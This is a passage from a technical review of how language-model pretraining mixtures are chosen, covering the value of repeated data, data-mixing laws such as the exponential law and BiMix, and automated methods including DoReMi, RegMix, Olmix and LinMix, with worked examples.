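An ordinary filter gives each page a weight of either zero or one. *Olmo 3* reports a finer method that repeats better pages more often. In tests that simulated a shortage of data, this method beat a simple quality cut-off at every level of repetition the developers tried.

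### What repeated text is worth

In the training loss, the tenth pass over a page has the same weight as the first. For predicting new text it is worth less, because the model has already learned much of what it can from that page. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for this loss of value in 2023, and Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, use it for the scarce part of a mixture. If a domain has D distinct tokens and training passes over them r times, the domain is worth

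D_T = D · (1 + ρ(r)), with ρ(r) = r₁ · (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁))

tokens of fresh text. The constant r₁, which researchers fit to experiments, controls how quickly repeats lose their value. While r is small compared with r₁, each pass counts almost fully. No number of passes can make the domain worth more than D · (1 + r₁).

With an assumed r₁ of 15, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9. This roughly matches Muennighoff and colleagues' finding that up to about four passes were almost as good as fresh text, that further passes helped noticeably until about 16, and that the gains ended at around 40. Four passes became a common rule of thumb, which Chen and colleagues, for example, used as the repetition limit in an *Olmix* experiment.

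Those results came from runs that repeated the whole dataset. In a mixture, usually only the scarce domains repeat, and the rest of the text is fresh. Sedova and colleagues, at Apple, studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. Most of the runs combined a small amount of German, French, Swahili or mathematical text with plentiful English or general web text. The number of passes that gave the lowest loss on the scarce domain rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The researchers think the fresh text keeps the model from overfitting to the repeated text.

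The best mixture weight for a scarce domain can vary a great deal even when the best number of passes over its data does not. The number of passes is r = h · D_total / D, where h is the domain's weight, D_total is the number of tokens in the run, and D is the number of unique tokens in the domain. With 50 million tokens of German, the best weight was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model but only 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter one. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so the best number of passes was roughly 20 for both.

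Sedova and colleagues turn this into a law for the loss on the scarce domain at a fixed model size:

L = E + A / D_eff^α + γ · h, with D_eff = (1 − h) · D_total + τ · D_T

D_eff is the total amount of useful data, counting fresh general tokens in full and tokens from the scarce domain at a discount. τ sets how much a scarce-domain token is worth relative to a fresh general one. E is the part of the loss that more data cannot reduce, A and α describe how fast the loss falls as useful data grows, and γ is a penalty on the weight itself. A developer can fit these constants on small runs and then search for the h with the lowest predicted loss.

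The researchers fitted the law to the first half of each run and tested it on the second half. At the median, the predicted mixture wasted 26% of the training tokens, meaning the best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer. The mixture predicted by a law that treated repeated tokens as fresh wasted 88%. Predictions for a larger model than any in the fit were much less reliable, wasting 24% for mathematics, 58% for German and at least 94% for French and Swahili. These tests also don't measure how much the models get worse at everything else, and their English benchmark scores fell as the share of German rose.

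The Apple experiments also show that the best quality threshold depends on the length of the training run, because a stricter filter leaves less text and a long run has to repeat it more. In one comparison, the top 1% of pages by quality came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the best loss with those pages was 2.80, against 2.33 with the larger set ranked between the 90th and 99th percentiles. When the researchers cut the sets to equal size, the strictest filter performed best throughout.

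### Small tests repeat too little

Developers often choose mixture weights by training on a fraction of the planned tokens, which repeats scarce text less often than the full run will. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts the choice. They mixed FineWeb with either WikiText (117 million tokens of highly rated Wikipedia articles) or a similar amount of biomedical abstracts from PubMed. They trained models with 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters to find the weights that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the smaller source.

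For the largest model, the full run used 3.74 billion tokens, and the best mixture was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, which meant about five passes over WikiText. A test with one sixteenth of the tokens pointed to using no FineWeb. Training on WikiText alone takes only two passes over it in a run that short, but would take 32 in the full run.

Zhou and colleagues corrected this by cutting the data along with the run. If T is the number of tokens in the full run, then

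passes = h · T / D = h · (T/16) / (D/16)

so a test on one sixteenth of the WikiText articles repeats them as often as the full run would at the same weight. One test of this kind missed the best FineWeb share by 0.10. With PubMed, matching the repetition reduced the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

Matching doesn't always help. For the 30-million-parameter model on WikiText, it increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 passes, and a sixteenth of WikiText probably contains too little distinct text for so much repetition. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model, a trend fitted to unmatched tests of three lengths had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for three matched tests. However, the unmatched tests together used 44% as many tokens as the full run, while a single matched test used about 6%. Each result rests mostly on single runs, and "best" refers to predicting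 WikiText or PubMed, not to performance on web text or benchmarks.

The optimum of about five passes seems to conflict with the 15 to 20 in the Apple study. One likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues trained their largest model on only about three tokens per parameter, whereas most of the Apple models were trained on about 100. Their smallest model, trained on about 125 tokens per parameter, did best with 24 passes. A fixed limit of four passes would be nearly optimal for the largest model but far too low for the smallest.

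### One corpus, step by step

Suppose a developer crawls a trillion tokens of web pages and lists them in the mixture table as a single row called "web". The crawl contains an average of six copies of each product page, three of each news article and two of each reference article. The developer keeps one copy of each, applies a filter that passes 10% of product text, 50% of news and 75% of reference text, and repeats the reference articles four times. All the figures are invented. The last row applies the formula for repeated text with r₁ = 15.

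| Step | Product pages | News articles | Reference articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 600 billion (60.0%) | 360 billion (36.0%) | 40 billion (4.0%) |
| Deduplication | 100 billion (41.7%) | 120 billion (50.0%) | 20 billion (8.3%) |
| Quality filter | 10 billion (11.8%) | 60 billion (70.6%) | 15 billion (17.6%) |
| Repetition: effective weight in the loss | 10 billion (7.7%) | 60 billion (46.2%) | 60 billion (46.2%) |
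| Equivalent in fresh text | 10 billion (7.9%) | 60 billion (47.7%) | 55.8 billion (44.4%) |

Reference articles rise from 4% of the crawl to 46% of the training loss, but the "web" row of the mixture table would be the same if they had stayed at 4%. Discounting repeated text because it is less useful than fresh text makes little difference at four passes. At 16 passes, reference articles would make up 77% of the loss, but only 69% of the data after converting repeated text to its equivalent in fresh text.

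## How well do data-mixing laws predict the effect of a mixture?

A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on each domain from the weights of its training mixture. Researchers train small models on a few dozen mixtures, measure the losses, and fit the formula's constants to them. If the formula also holds for mixtures that nobody has trained on, a developer can use it to search for the best weights instead of training a model on each candidate mixture.

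### The exponential law

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two domains, code from GitHub and ordinary web pages. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, with GitHub's weight running from 25% to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the loss on a domain, the logarithm of the remainder fell in a straight line as that domain's weight rose. They tried four ways of extending this pattern to more domains and settled on

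Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + kᵢ · exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼ · wⱼ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from domain i, and wⱼ is the mixture weight of domain j. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and kᵢ, normally positive, scales the part that the mixture can change. Each tᵢⱼ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a more negative value means that domain j reduces that loss more.

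Ye and colleagues tested the formula on mixtures of GitHub, books and web pages. They fitted its constants on 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was 0.037 on GitHub, 0.007 on books and 0.008 on web pages. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88, 0.13 and 0.10, so the law's errors were more than 90% smaller in each domain. The same comparison is useful for all such results, because a relative error of 1% or 2% may be less impressive than it sounds. The web losses ranged only from about 3.0 to 3.3, so even the midpoint guess was off by just 3%.

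### A two-domain example

Suppose a fit to mixtures of web text and code gives these (invented) constants:

| Loss on | c | k | t for web text | t for code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 2.5 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Code | 1.0 | 2 | −1 | −5 |

If x is the weight on code, the weight on web text is 1 − x, and the law becomes

web loss = 2.5 + exp(−2 + 1.5x)

code loss = 1.0 + 2 · exp(−1 − 4x)

The best x depends on the outer objective. The table below shows one objective that weights web loss at 80% and code loss at 20%, and another that weights them equally.

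| Weight on code | Web loss | Code loss | 80/20 objective | Equal objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.64 | 1.74 | 2.455 | 2.186 |
| 25% | 2.70 | 1.27 | 2.412 | 1.984 |
| 50% | 2.79 | 1.10 | 2.449 | 1.943 |
| 100% | 3.11 | 1.01 | 2.688 | 2.060 |

At the best mixture, a little more code raises the web part of the objective by exactly as much as it lowers the code part. For the 80/20 objective this means

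0.8 · 1.5 · exp(−2 + 1.5x) = 0.2 · 8 · exp(−1 − 4x)

which gives x ≈ 0.23. The equal objective gives x ≈ 0.49.

Only the differences between the t values in a row are meaningful, so a negative t doesn't by itself show that one domain helps another, as Ye and colleagues interpret it. In this example, the t for code in the web row is −0.5, yet web loss rises with every extra point of code, because the code replaces web text, which helps more. Since the weights sum to one, adding 1 to both t values in the web row and dividing k by e leaves every prediction the same but changes the t for code to +0.5.

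Ye and colleagues also fitted the law to five broad domains of the Pile. Most pairs of domains had little effect on each other, but training on dialogue helped with web text, and training on code and mathematics hurt performance on prose. Because of the point about signs, "hurt" is best read as "helped less than other text would have, given the same share".

### From small runs to a large one

The constants apply to one model size and one length of training. Fitting them at full scale would take dozens of full runs, so Ye and colleagues nest the mixing law inside two ordinary scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models grow and training lengthens:

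1. They train small models of several sizes on each of 20 mixtures.
2. For each mixture and size, they fit a power law to the loss over the course of the run and extend it to the planned number of steps.
3. For each mixture, they fit a second power law across the model sizes and extend it to the planned size.
4. They fit the mixing law to the 20 predicted losses and search it for the best weights.

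The mixing law in step 4 is thus fitted to predictions rather than measurements, so any error in the first two extrapolations carries over into it.

The main test in "Data Mixing Laws" used small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters and 30 billion training tokens, to choose a mixture for a model with a billion parameters. The larger model trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public corpus with seven sources, and the outer objective was loss on the Pile. With the predicted mixture, the larger model matched the final loss of RedPajama's default mixture after 73% of the steps. By the end of training, its loss was one that the default mixture would have needed 48% more steps to reach. The 48% figure is an extrapolation, because nobody trained a model on the default mixture for that long. The pipeline predicted losses somewhat below the real ones, but it ranked the two mixtures correctly.

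Ye and colleagues trained small models on 20 mixtures at four model sizes. By their formula, these runs took roughly five times as much computation as the single large run they were meant to improve. They expect the small runs to take between a fiftieth and a fifth as much computation as the large one if the scaling laws extrapolate over a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computation, but the factor in their own test was far smaller.

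### Laws that include training length and model size

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, put training length into the formula itself. Their law, BiMix, gives the loss on a domain as

L = (A / w^α) · (B / s^β + C)

where w is the domain's own weight, s is the number of training steps, and each domain has its own five constants. Halving a domain's weight multiplies its loss by 2^α, at any point in training. For the 22 domains of the Pile, BiMix needs 110 constants and the exponential law 528, so BiMix can make do with far fewer training runs.

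BiMix makes this saving by ignoring every other domain's weight when it predicts a domain's loss. It also implies that a domain's loss grows without limit as its weight approaches zero. Ye and colleagues had rejected power laws because of this implication, since a model trained on no text from a domain still predicts that text tolerably well from what it learned elsewhere.

Ge and colleagues report that BiMix predicted the loss at the end of training with an average error below 0.2%. This was an easy test, because they measured the loss every 5 billion tokens and predicted only the last point of each run, at about 100 billion tokens, from the earlier points of the same run. In a harder test, they fitted the law on four mixtures and used it to predict the loss for two others. On the Pile, the average R² (the share of variation that the law accounts for) was 0.97, and the lowest for any domain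 was 0.79. But this variation is the fall in loss during a single run, so a law can get a high R² by matching the usual decline in loss during training.

Shukor and colleagues object that BiMix treats all domains other than the target as interchangeable, when one might be very useful for the target and another useless. They compared BiMix with their own law on four domains, fitting both on 25 mixtures. On new mixtures, BiMix's average error was 2.26% for GitHub and 0.62% for Wikipedia, compared with 0.26% and 0.17% for their law.

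The simpler of their two laws, called additive, is

L = E + 1 / (Σⱼ Cⱼ · wⱼ^γⱼ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first two terms are the loss floor, which a model would approach if size and data grew without limit. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. The mixture affects only the floor, so a given increase in size or data lowers the loss by the same amount whatever the weights, and the best mixture is the same at every scale.

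In the second version, the joint law, A and B depend on the weights as well:

A(w) = (Σⱼ aⱼ · wⱼ)^γ_A and B(w) = (Σⱼ bⱼ · wⱼ)^γ_B

The mixture can now change how much a model gains from more parameters or data, so the best mixture can change with scale. Suppose a code-heavy mixture has a floor of 2.1 and a data term of 0.3, while a web-heavy mixture has a floor of 2.0 and a data term of 0.5. The code-heavy mixture has the lower loss, at 2.4 against 2.5. If more tokens cut both data terms to a fifth, it has the higher loss, at 2.16 against 2.10. The additive law can't represent such a reversal, but something like it seems to happen. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe code and mathematics as speeding up learning when data is limited and mattering less as the token count grows.

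Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven domains, and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion parameters. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint law, but errors varied a lot across domains. The joint law cut the error from 4.5% to 2.1% on Wikipedia but raised it from 1.2% to 2.5% on GitHub.

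### How the laws compare on many domains

Most of these tests used between three and seven domains. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) compared the laws on 64 one-billion-parameter models, each trained on a different random mixture of 17 domains from the Pile. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the rest.

| Law | Average relative error | Average absolute error | Constants |
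|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 7.0% | 0.059 | 323 |
| BiMix | 3.0% | 0.144 | 34 |
| Additive | 2.2% | 0.052 | 595 |
| Dai and Zheng's law | 1.5% | 0.034 | 85 |

The exponential law has the worst relative error and BiMix the worst absolute error. The same absolute error is larger in relative terms on domains with low losses, such as code. By either measure, the established laws did much worse here than on four domains, where Shukor and colleagues found errors of 0.2% to 0.4% for the exponential law and under 0.2% for the additive law.

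Dai and Zheng's own law comes from a theory of why domains interact. They assume that all domains share basic skills, such as grammar, and that each also has a long tail of increasingly rare specialised skills. A model can hold only a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its weighted loss the most, so raising one domain's weight pushes out the rarest skills of the others. A second term in the law represents noise in what the model has learned, and this noise shrinks as the model trains on more examples from a domain.

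This second term explains why the best training weights can differ from the weights in the outer objective. Shukor and colleagues found, with four domains of the Pile, that the predicted optimum always differed from the target unless the target was a single domain. If limited capacity were the only factor, the two would be equal, and a developer who cared equally about four domains should train on a quarter of each. On Dai and Zheng's account, domains that are harder to learn need extra examples to reduce the noise, so the best mixture shifts towards them.

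### Thresholds that a smooth law misses

All these formulas are smooth, so they predict that a small change in weight always produces a small change in loss. But when Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with web text, their model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies until the weight passed about 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, given four times as many biographies, answered almost no questions correctly at a weight of 30% and about 80% at 40%. The held-out loss also changed abruptly, so the effect doesn't come from counting only exact answers.

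The exponential law and BiMix both predict that the first few percentage points of a helpful domain's weight bring the largest gains, so neither has the right shape for a loss that stays flat until the weight passes a threshold. Suppose the loss on a domain stays at 3.0 for all weights up to 30%, then falls to 2.4 at 40% and 2.1 at 50%. An exponential curve fitted to the losses at 30%, 40% and 50% predicts a loss of 6.6 at 10% and 4.2 at 20%. A developer using it would expect a large gain from raising the weight from 10% to 20%, when the real gain is zero. A curve fitted only to weights below 30% would be flat, so it would predict that the domain doesn't help at any weight.

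The additive law can produce a flat stretch followed by a drop if γ is greater than one. But its floor doesn't depend on model size, whereas Gu and colleagues found that the critical weight falls as model size grows, following a power law. The runs behind the additive law also gave every domain a weight of at least 10%, so they provide no direct evidence about small weights. Many specialised domains have much smaller weights in practice, such as Wikipedia's 0.04% in Olmo 3.

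Gu and colleagues also explain their thresholds by competition for capacity, which makes it less obvious why smooth laws work as well as they do. The likely reason is that the biographies all became worth storing at once, while in Dai and Zheng's theory a domain's skills range from common to rare, and each has its own threshold. As the domain's weight rises, the model learns one skill after another, so the average loss falls smoothly. If so, a mixing law can predict the loss on a domain well without revealing that a particular body of facts within it has dropped below its threshold.

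The cause of the thresholds is not settled. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) attributes them to the speed of learning rather than to how the model divides its capacity. It argues that when a domain's share of the mixture is below a critical level, the model learns effectively nothing from it in any realistic length of training. On either explanation, a small model's failure to learn from a domain reveals little about whether a large model would learn from it at the same weight.

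### Does the best mixture stay the same at larger scale?

Ye and colleagues ranked 20 mixtures by loss at several model sizes and training lengths. The rankings were broadly similar, but no more than 10 of the 20 mixtures kept the same order across all model sizes, and no more than 11 across training lengths. One cause is changes in how often a scarce domain repeats, which Zhou and colleagues point out the usual laws ignore.

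Dai and Zheng tested whether a law can predict how the best mixture changes with model size. They fitted their law on models with 200 million parameters and used it to calculate the best mixture for 700 million. At 700 million, that mixture gave a lower loss than the one that was best at 200 million. In a second test, they fitted the law only on models with 122 million parameters and used it to choose a mixture for a billion. That mixture matched the final loss of one chosen with the additive law, which Shukor and colleagues had fitted on a wide range of sizes, including the target size.

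Ignoring the shift may do little harm over a modest range of scales. When Shukor and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on text and images, mixtures from the additive and joint laws performed about equally well. The optimum also barely moved when they changed how the learning rate declined during training. However, their largest runs used 160 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's main pretraining stage used 5.93 trillion, 37 times as many. Over that range, the error from ignoring the shift could become significant, even if it is negligible over a few doublings.

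### Changing the domains

A fitted law has a constant for every training domain, so adding a domain means new runs and a new fit. Changing what a domain contains can also invalidate a law, and this is easier to overlook. Under the exponential law, if web text is always 70% articles and 30% forum posts, its constant is the weighted average of theirs:

t_web = 0.7 · t_articles + 0.3 · t_forums

If the values are −2 for articles and −0.5 for forum posts, t_web is −1.55. If a new quality filter changes the split to 50/50, t_web becomes −1.25, even though the weight of "web" in the mixture table hasn't changed. A developer who has fitted only the combined domain can't work out the two separate constants, so they can't correct for the change.

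Overlap between domains seems to be less of a problem. Ye and colleagues built two artificial domains that were each half Wikipedia, and the law still fitted the results. But they list the vague definition of "domain" as a limitation, and suggest that grouping similar texts into domains might work better than the existing source labels they used.

The evaluation domains are more flexible. For their test on the Pile, Ye and colleagues treated the validation text as a blend of 30 unnamed domains and estimated each domain's share as part of the fit. This works for text of unknown composition, such as users' questions, but the fitted constants no longer correspond to anything a person could name.

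### From loss to benchmark scores

A lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers, which are what developers usually want. Ge and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on a mixture chosen with the exponential law. Its loss fell faster than the baseline's, but its scores on question-answering tasks were about the same. A model trained on a mixture chosen with their own law beat the baseline on both measures. The comparison between the two laws deserves some caution because Ge and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method.

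One remedy is to choose held-out text that resembles the tasks. Shukor and colleagues fitted the additive law to the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset that developers use to turn pretrained models into assistants. They then trained four 7-billion-parameter models on 150 billion tokens each and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The model trained on the mixture chosen for OpenHermes scored 37%. The model trained on the mixture chosen for the average loss over the training domains scored 32%, the one with equal weights scored 30%, and the one with the corpus's natural distribution scored 25%, the same as guessing. On several other benchmarks, the four models scored within two or three points of each other.

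The mixture optimised for average loss was 17% Wikipedia and 12% Common Crawl. The mixture optimised for OpenHermes was 37% Common Crawl and had no Wikipedia, which the researchers raised to 1% by hand. A weight of zero is far outside the range of the fitted mixtures, so the fitted law is weak evidence for that figure. Even so, changing the evaluation text shifted the optimised weights more than most of the prediction errors discussed above are likely to.

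Another approach is to predict benchmark accuracy directly. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) does this by extending a law based on mixture and model size. The paper reports higher scores than baseline methods on models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active for any one token.

### Reading trade-offs from the constants

A mixture table states how much each domain counts in training, but not what the developer gave up by choosing those weights. A fitted law supplies that information. Under the exponential law, moving a small share δ of the mixture from domain m to domain j changes the loss on domain i by about

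δ · (Lᵢ − cᵢ) · (tᵢⱼ − tᵢₘ)

In the invented example, when code has a weight of 25%, moving one more percentage point from web text to code raises the web loss by 0.003 and lowers the code loss by 0.011. A developer who stops at 25% is therefore acting as if web loss mattered about 3.7 times as much as code loss. Someone with both the mixture and the law could use this ratio to estimate the developer's outer objective even if it was never stated, assuming the developer chose the weights well.

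Ye and colleagues used a simple version of their law when they continued training a small model on a blend of the Pile and Python code. After they fitted it to four blends, the law correctly predicted how much Python they could include before the model got worse at the Pile.

These exchange rates hold only for the model size, training length and domain contents used to fit the law. With a larger model or a different web filter, a mixture with the same 25% of code could imply quite different priorities.

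## What do automated mixture methods optimise for?

A developer who uses a fitted law to find the best weights must first choose which loss to minimise. Every automatic method for choosing a mixture depends on such a choice, called its outer objective, though some methods build it in, so a user may not notice it.

### DoReMi and the worst-predicted domain

Xie and colleagues designed DoReMi to choose weights without consulting any benchmark. Its aim is that the model shouldn't fall far behind on any domain. The developer

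1. trains a small reference model on a starting mixture, such as the default weights of the Pile;
2. trains a second model of the same size, the proxy, on batches drawn equally from all domains, with a loss weight αᵢ on each domain i;
3. at every step, measures each domain's excess loss, which is how much worse the proxy predicts that domain than the reference model does, and raises the loss weights of the domains where the excess is large;
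4. averages the loss weights over all the steps;
5. uses the averages as sampling shares for the large model, which then trains in the ordinary way.

If Lᵢ is the loss per token on domain i, steps 2 and 3 aim to solve

min over θ, max over α, of Σᵢ αᵢ · (Lᵢ(θ) − Lᵢ(reference))

For any θ, the inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the largest excess loss, so the objective is to make that largest excess loss as small as possible. Subtracting the reference loss keeps the method from giving text more weight merely because it is unpredictable. A domain full of random serial numbers has a high loss under both models, so its excess is small, as is the excess of a domain with a low loss under both.

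In practice, the weights move gradually. At each step the program computes

αᵢ ← αᵢ · exp(η · λᵢ)

where λᵢ is the excess loss on the current batch, with negative values for single tokens set to zero, and η is a step size, which Xie and colleagues set to 1. The program then rescales the weights to sum to one and blends in 0.1% of equal weights so that no domain disappears. Suppose three domains start at a third each and have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0. After one step, their weights are about 44%, 29% and 27%. If the excess losses stayed the same for ten steps, the first domain would have more than 95%. Normally they don't, because the proxy now learns mostly from the first domain and catches up on it.

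The reference losses don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient. With the weights held fixed, the proxy and the large model are therefore both trained to minimise an ordinary mixture-weighted loss. In theory, training the large model with the final weights α may still limit its excess loss on the worst domain, because at an exact solution of the minimax problem, the model with the smallest worst-case excess loss also minimises the loss weighted by α. But training a neural network doesn't guarantee an exact solution, and a proxy with 280 million parameters may have high excess loss on different domains from a model with 8 billion.

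Xie and colleagues used models of those two sizes in their main test, published in 2023. The two small runs took 8% as much computation as the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the Pile with the resulting weights, averaged 6.5 percentage points higher on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks than one trained with the default weights. It reached in 75,000 steps the accuracy that the other model reached in 200,000. Scores rose on trivia questions based on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia's weight fell from 9.2% to 7.0%.

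DoReMi's weights change with the size of the proxy model. The 280-million-parameter proxy gave 61% of the weight to one set of web pages, while a billion-parameter proxy weighted a different set most heavily. The larger proxy also performed worse than an ordinarily trained model on all 22 domains. Yuan and colleagues found that DoReMi's weights also vary widely during the proxy run. They propose ByDoRe, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set and steers it towards low loss on a chosen validation set.

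DoReMi's objective also depends on how the developer divides the text, because any domain can count as the "worst", whatever its size. PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, made up 0.27% of the Pile's default mixture but got the same protection as the web pages, and its weight rose tenfold, to 2.7%. A badly predicted topic inside a large domain gets no such protection, because the method uses only the domain's average.

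### Fitting a curve to many small models

A second family of methods fits a function to the results of many small runs and searches it for the best weights. The function can be a simple formula, as in a data-mixing law, or something more complex. An influential example is RegMix, published by Qian Liu and colleagues in 2025. In one set-up, they trained 512 proxy models with a million parameters each on mixtures of 17 domains and fitted an ensemble of decision trees to the results. RegMix then uses the fitted trees to score a large pool of random candidate mixtures and averages the best ones.

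According to Belenki and colleagues, RegMix chooses mixture weights to minimise the loss on a single training domain. It therefore gives weight to books and code only if they help the model predict that domain.

All such methods rely on mixtures ranking in roughly the same order for small models and large ones. In Olmix, Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing small proxies with billion-parameter models. The rank correlation was about 0.73 for proxies with a million parameters and about 0.89 for proxies with 15 million or more. They also found that the "1M" proxies built by RegMix's public code have closer to 15 million parameters. The outer objective affects how small a proxy can be. Belenki and colleagues found that even small proxies ranked mixtures well by loss on one web domain, but the smallest were much less accurate when they had to rank mixtures correctly on three different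 averages at once.

### How Olmix works

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, developed Olmix while building Olmo 3. They tested each design choice separately, which makes the method's aims unusually easy to see. For m domains, the procedure is:

1. Draw at least 3(m + 1) random mixtures centred on the natural distribution, or 75 for 24 domains. Train a proxy with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens of each.
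2. Score every proxy in bits per byte on the 52 tasks of the outer objective.
3. For each task, fit the exponential mixing law, giving 52 curves f₁ to f₅₂.
4. Find the weights w that minimise the average predicted score plus a penalty:

(1/52) · Σᵢ fᵢ(w) + λ · Σⱼ wⱼ · ln(wⱼ / nⱼ), with every wⱼ at most k · Nⱼ / R

Here nⱼ is domain j's natural share, Nⱼ is its number of available tokens, and R is the length of the planned run in tokens. Chen and colleagues recommend λ = 0.05, and their main experiments use k = 4, which allows at most four passes over any domain.

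The first term contains the most obvious aim, average performance over 52 tasks, but this average gives more weight to areas that are split into more tasks. It counts subtasks separately, so each programming language or exam subject can be its own task. If 10 of the 52 tasks were programming languages (an invented figure), code would make up 19% of the objective. Adding tests in ten more languages would raise that to 32%, and the search would shift weight towards code even though nobody had decided that code matters more.

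The penalty in the second term grows as the mixture moves away from the natural distribution. If the natural distribution is 90% web text and 10% code, a 60/40 mixture incurs a penalty of 0.05 × 0.31, or about 0.016 bits per byte. That is more than the 0.009 that Chen and colleagues gained by fitting a curve to each task instead of one curve to the average. The penalty exists because the fitted curves contain errors. Without it, the search found weights with the best predicted score, but a billion-parameter model trained on them did worse than one trained on the penalised weights. As a side effect, when two mixtures have nearly the same predicted score, the method chooses the one closer to the data the developer happened to collect.

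The cap on repetition matters more in longer runs. A domain with 50 billion tokens can make up as much as 20% of a one-trillion-token run, but only 3.3% of a six-trillion-token run. When Chen and colleagues loosened the cap, software development gained weight and literature lost it. They infer that literature had a larger share under the tight cap mostly because more useful text was in short supply. Someone who saw only the weights under the tight cap might have concluded that the developers valued literature.

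Developers keep adding and revising datasets, and repeating the whole search each time takes a lot of computation. Olmix can instead freeze the ratios among unchanged domains and search only for their combined weight. For example, if three domains have weights of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a new search gives a fourth domain 60%, the first three shrink to 10%, 10% and 20%. Over five updates ending with 64 domains, this took 216 proxy runs, compared with 832 for repeating the full search each time. The resulting billion-parameter model scored 11.6% better in average bits per byte than one trained on the natural distribution, close to the 12.2% gain from full searches. Estimated roughly as parameters times tokens, the 216 proxy runs took about a fifth as much computation as one billion-parameter run. However, if the developer changes the list of tasks, the frozen ratios still reflect the old list.

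### Same text, different targets

Belenki and colleagues show most clearly how much the outer objective matters, because they kept the text and the model size fixed and changed the target. They used the seven domains of SlimPajama, a cleaned public corpus. To predict the effect of a mixture, they trained one small model on each domain alone and averaged the models' predictions using the mixture weights. This gives an estimate of the mixture's loss that takes little compute, and they fed it into a regression along with the weights. With 25 proxies, adding this estimate raised the rank correlation of a simple linear fit from 0.65 to 0.95 on their broadest target.

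They then optimised the weights for three targets: the average loss on the seven training domains, the average loss on four sets of reading-comprehension and science questions, and the sum of the two. They trained a billion-parameter model on each mixture for 100 billion tokens and tested each model on ten other tasks.

| | Target: training domains | Target: questions | Target: both | Natural distribution |
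|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 7.9% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Books | 9.3% | 24.1% | 28.6% | 4.2% |
| C4 (web pages) | 22.8% | 29.5% | 37.1% | 26.6% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 13.4% | 45.8% | 25.8% | 52.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 10.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| StackExchange | 14.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Wikipedia | 21.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Perplexity on training domains | 8.04 | 10.44 | 9.26 | 8.45 |
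| Perplexity on the four question sets | 22.89 | 19.96 | 20.59 | 20.81 |
| Accuracy on ten other tasks | 35.2% | 38.2% | 38.3% | 37.0% |

The two models trained for a single target each had the lowest loss on it. The model trained for both had average losses (the logarithms of the perplexities) that add up to 5.25, worse than the 5.17 for the natural distribution, although it scored highest on the ten other tasks. The optimiser gave no weight to the domains listed at 0.1%; those entries come from the 1% of equal weights that the researchers blended in afterwards. None of the question sets tests programming, so code had no value in the search. Under Olmix, whose task list includes code, software development gained weight whenever the cap allowed it. Neither outcome is much evidence of how useful code is in general.

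Readers can also misjudge what a model will be good at from its mixture weights. The model trained with 0.1% Wikipedia answered 17.6% of TriviaQA's questions correctly, while the one trained with 21.6% Wikipedia answered 9.4%. In an earlier set of runs, Belenki and colleagues found that models with lower loss on GitHub tended to have slightly lower accuracy on the ten tasks. A developer who lowers the average loss over all training domains is therefore partly working against those tasks.

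*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) trains each proxy model on an extreme mixture, in which nearly every domain is either absent or at its cap. These mixtures differ enough for a plain linear regression to estimate each domain's value. The method then chooses the final weights by filling the most valuable domain to its cap, then the next, until the mixture is full.

The researchers applied LinMix to 24 web topics and targeted HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The linear solution filled four topics to their caps: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and "Adult". The cap was nearly six times a topic's natural share. They then trained on a softened version of this mixture, which added four more topics. Chen and colleagues, who used the same 24 topics, mention adult content as an example of what the best mixtures for their 52 tasks probably leave out.

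Presumably nobody who targets HellaSwag wants a model trained heavily on adult websites. Familiarity with everyday physical situations helps on the benchmark, and those pages may happen to supply it. But the training loss contains only the weight, not the reason for it, so the model also learns everything else on the pages. A developer could use mixture weights in the same way for an undisclosed aim, such as making the model assign especially high probability to favourable text about the company's products. None of these papers describes anything like that, but the weights alone would not rule it out.

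### Do the methods beat simple baselines?

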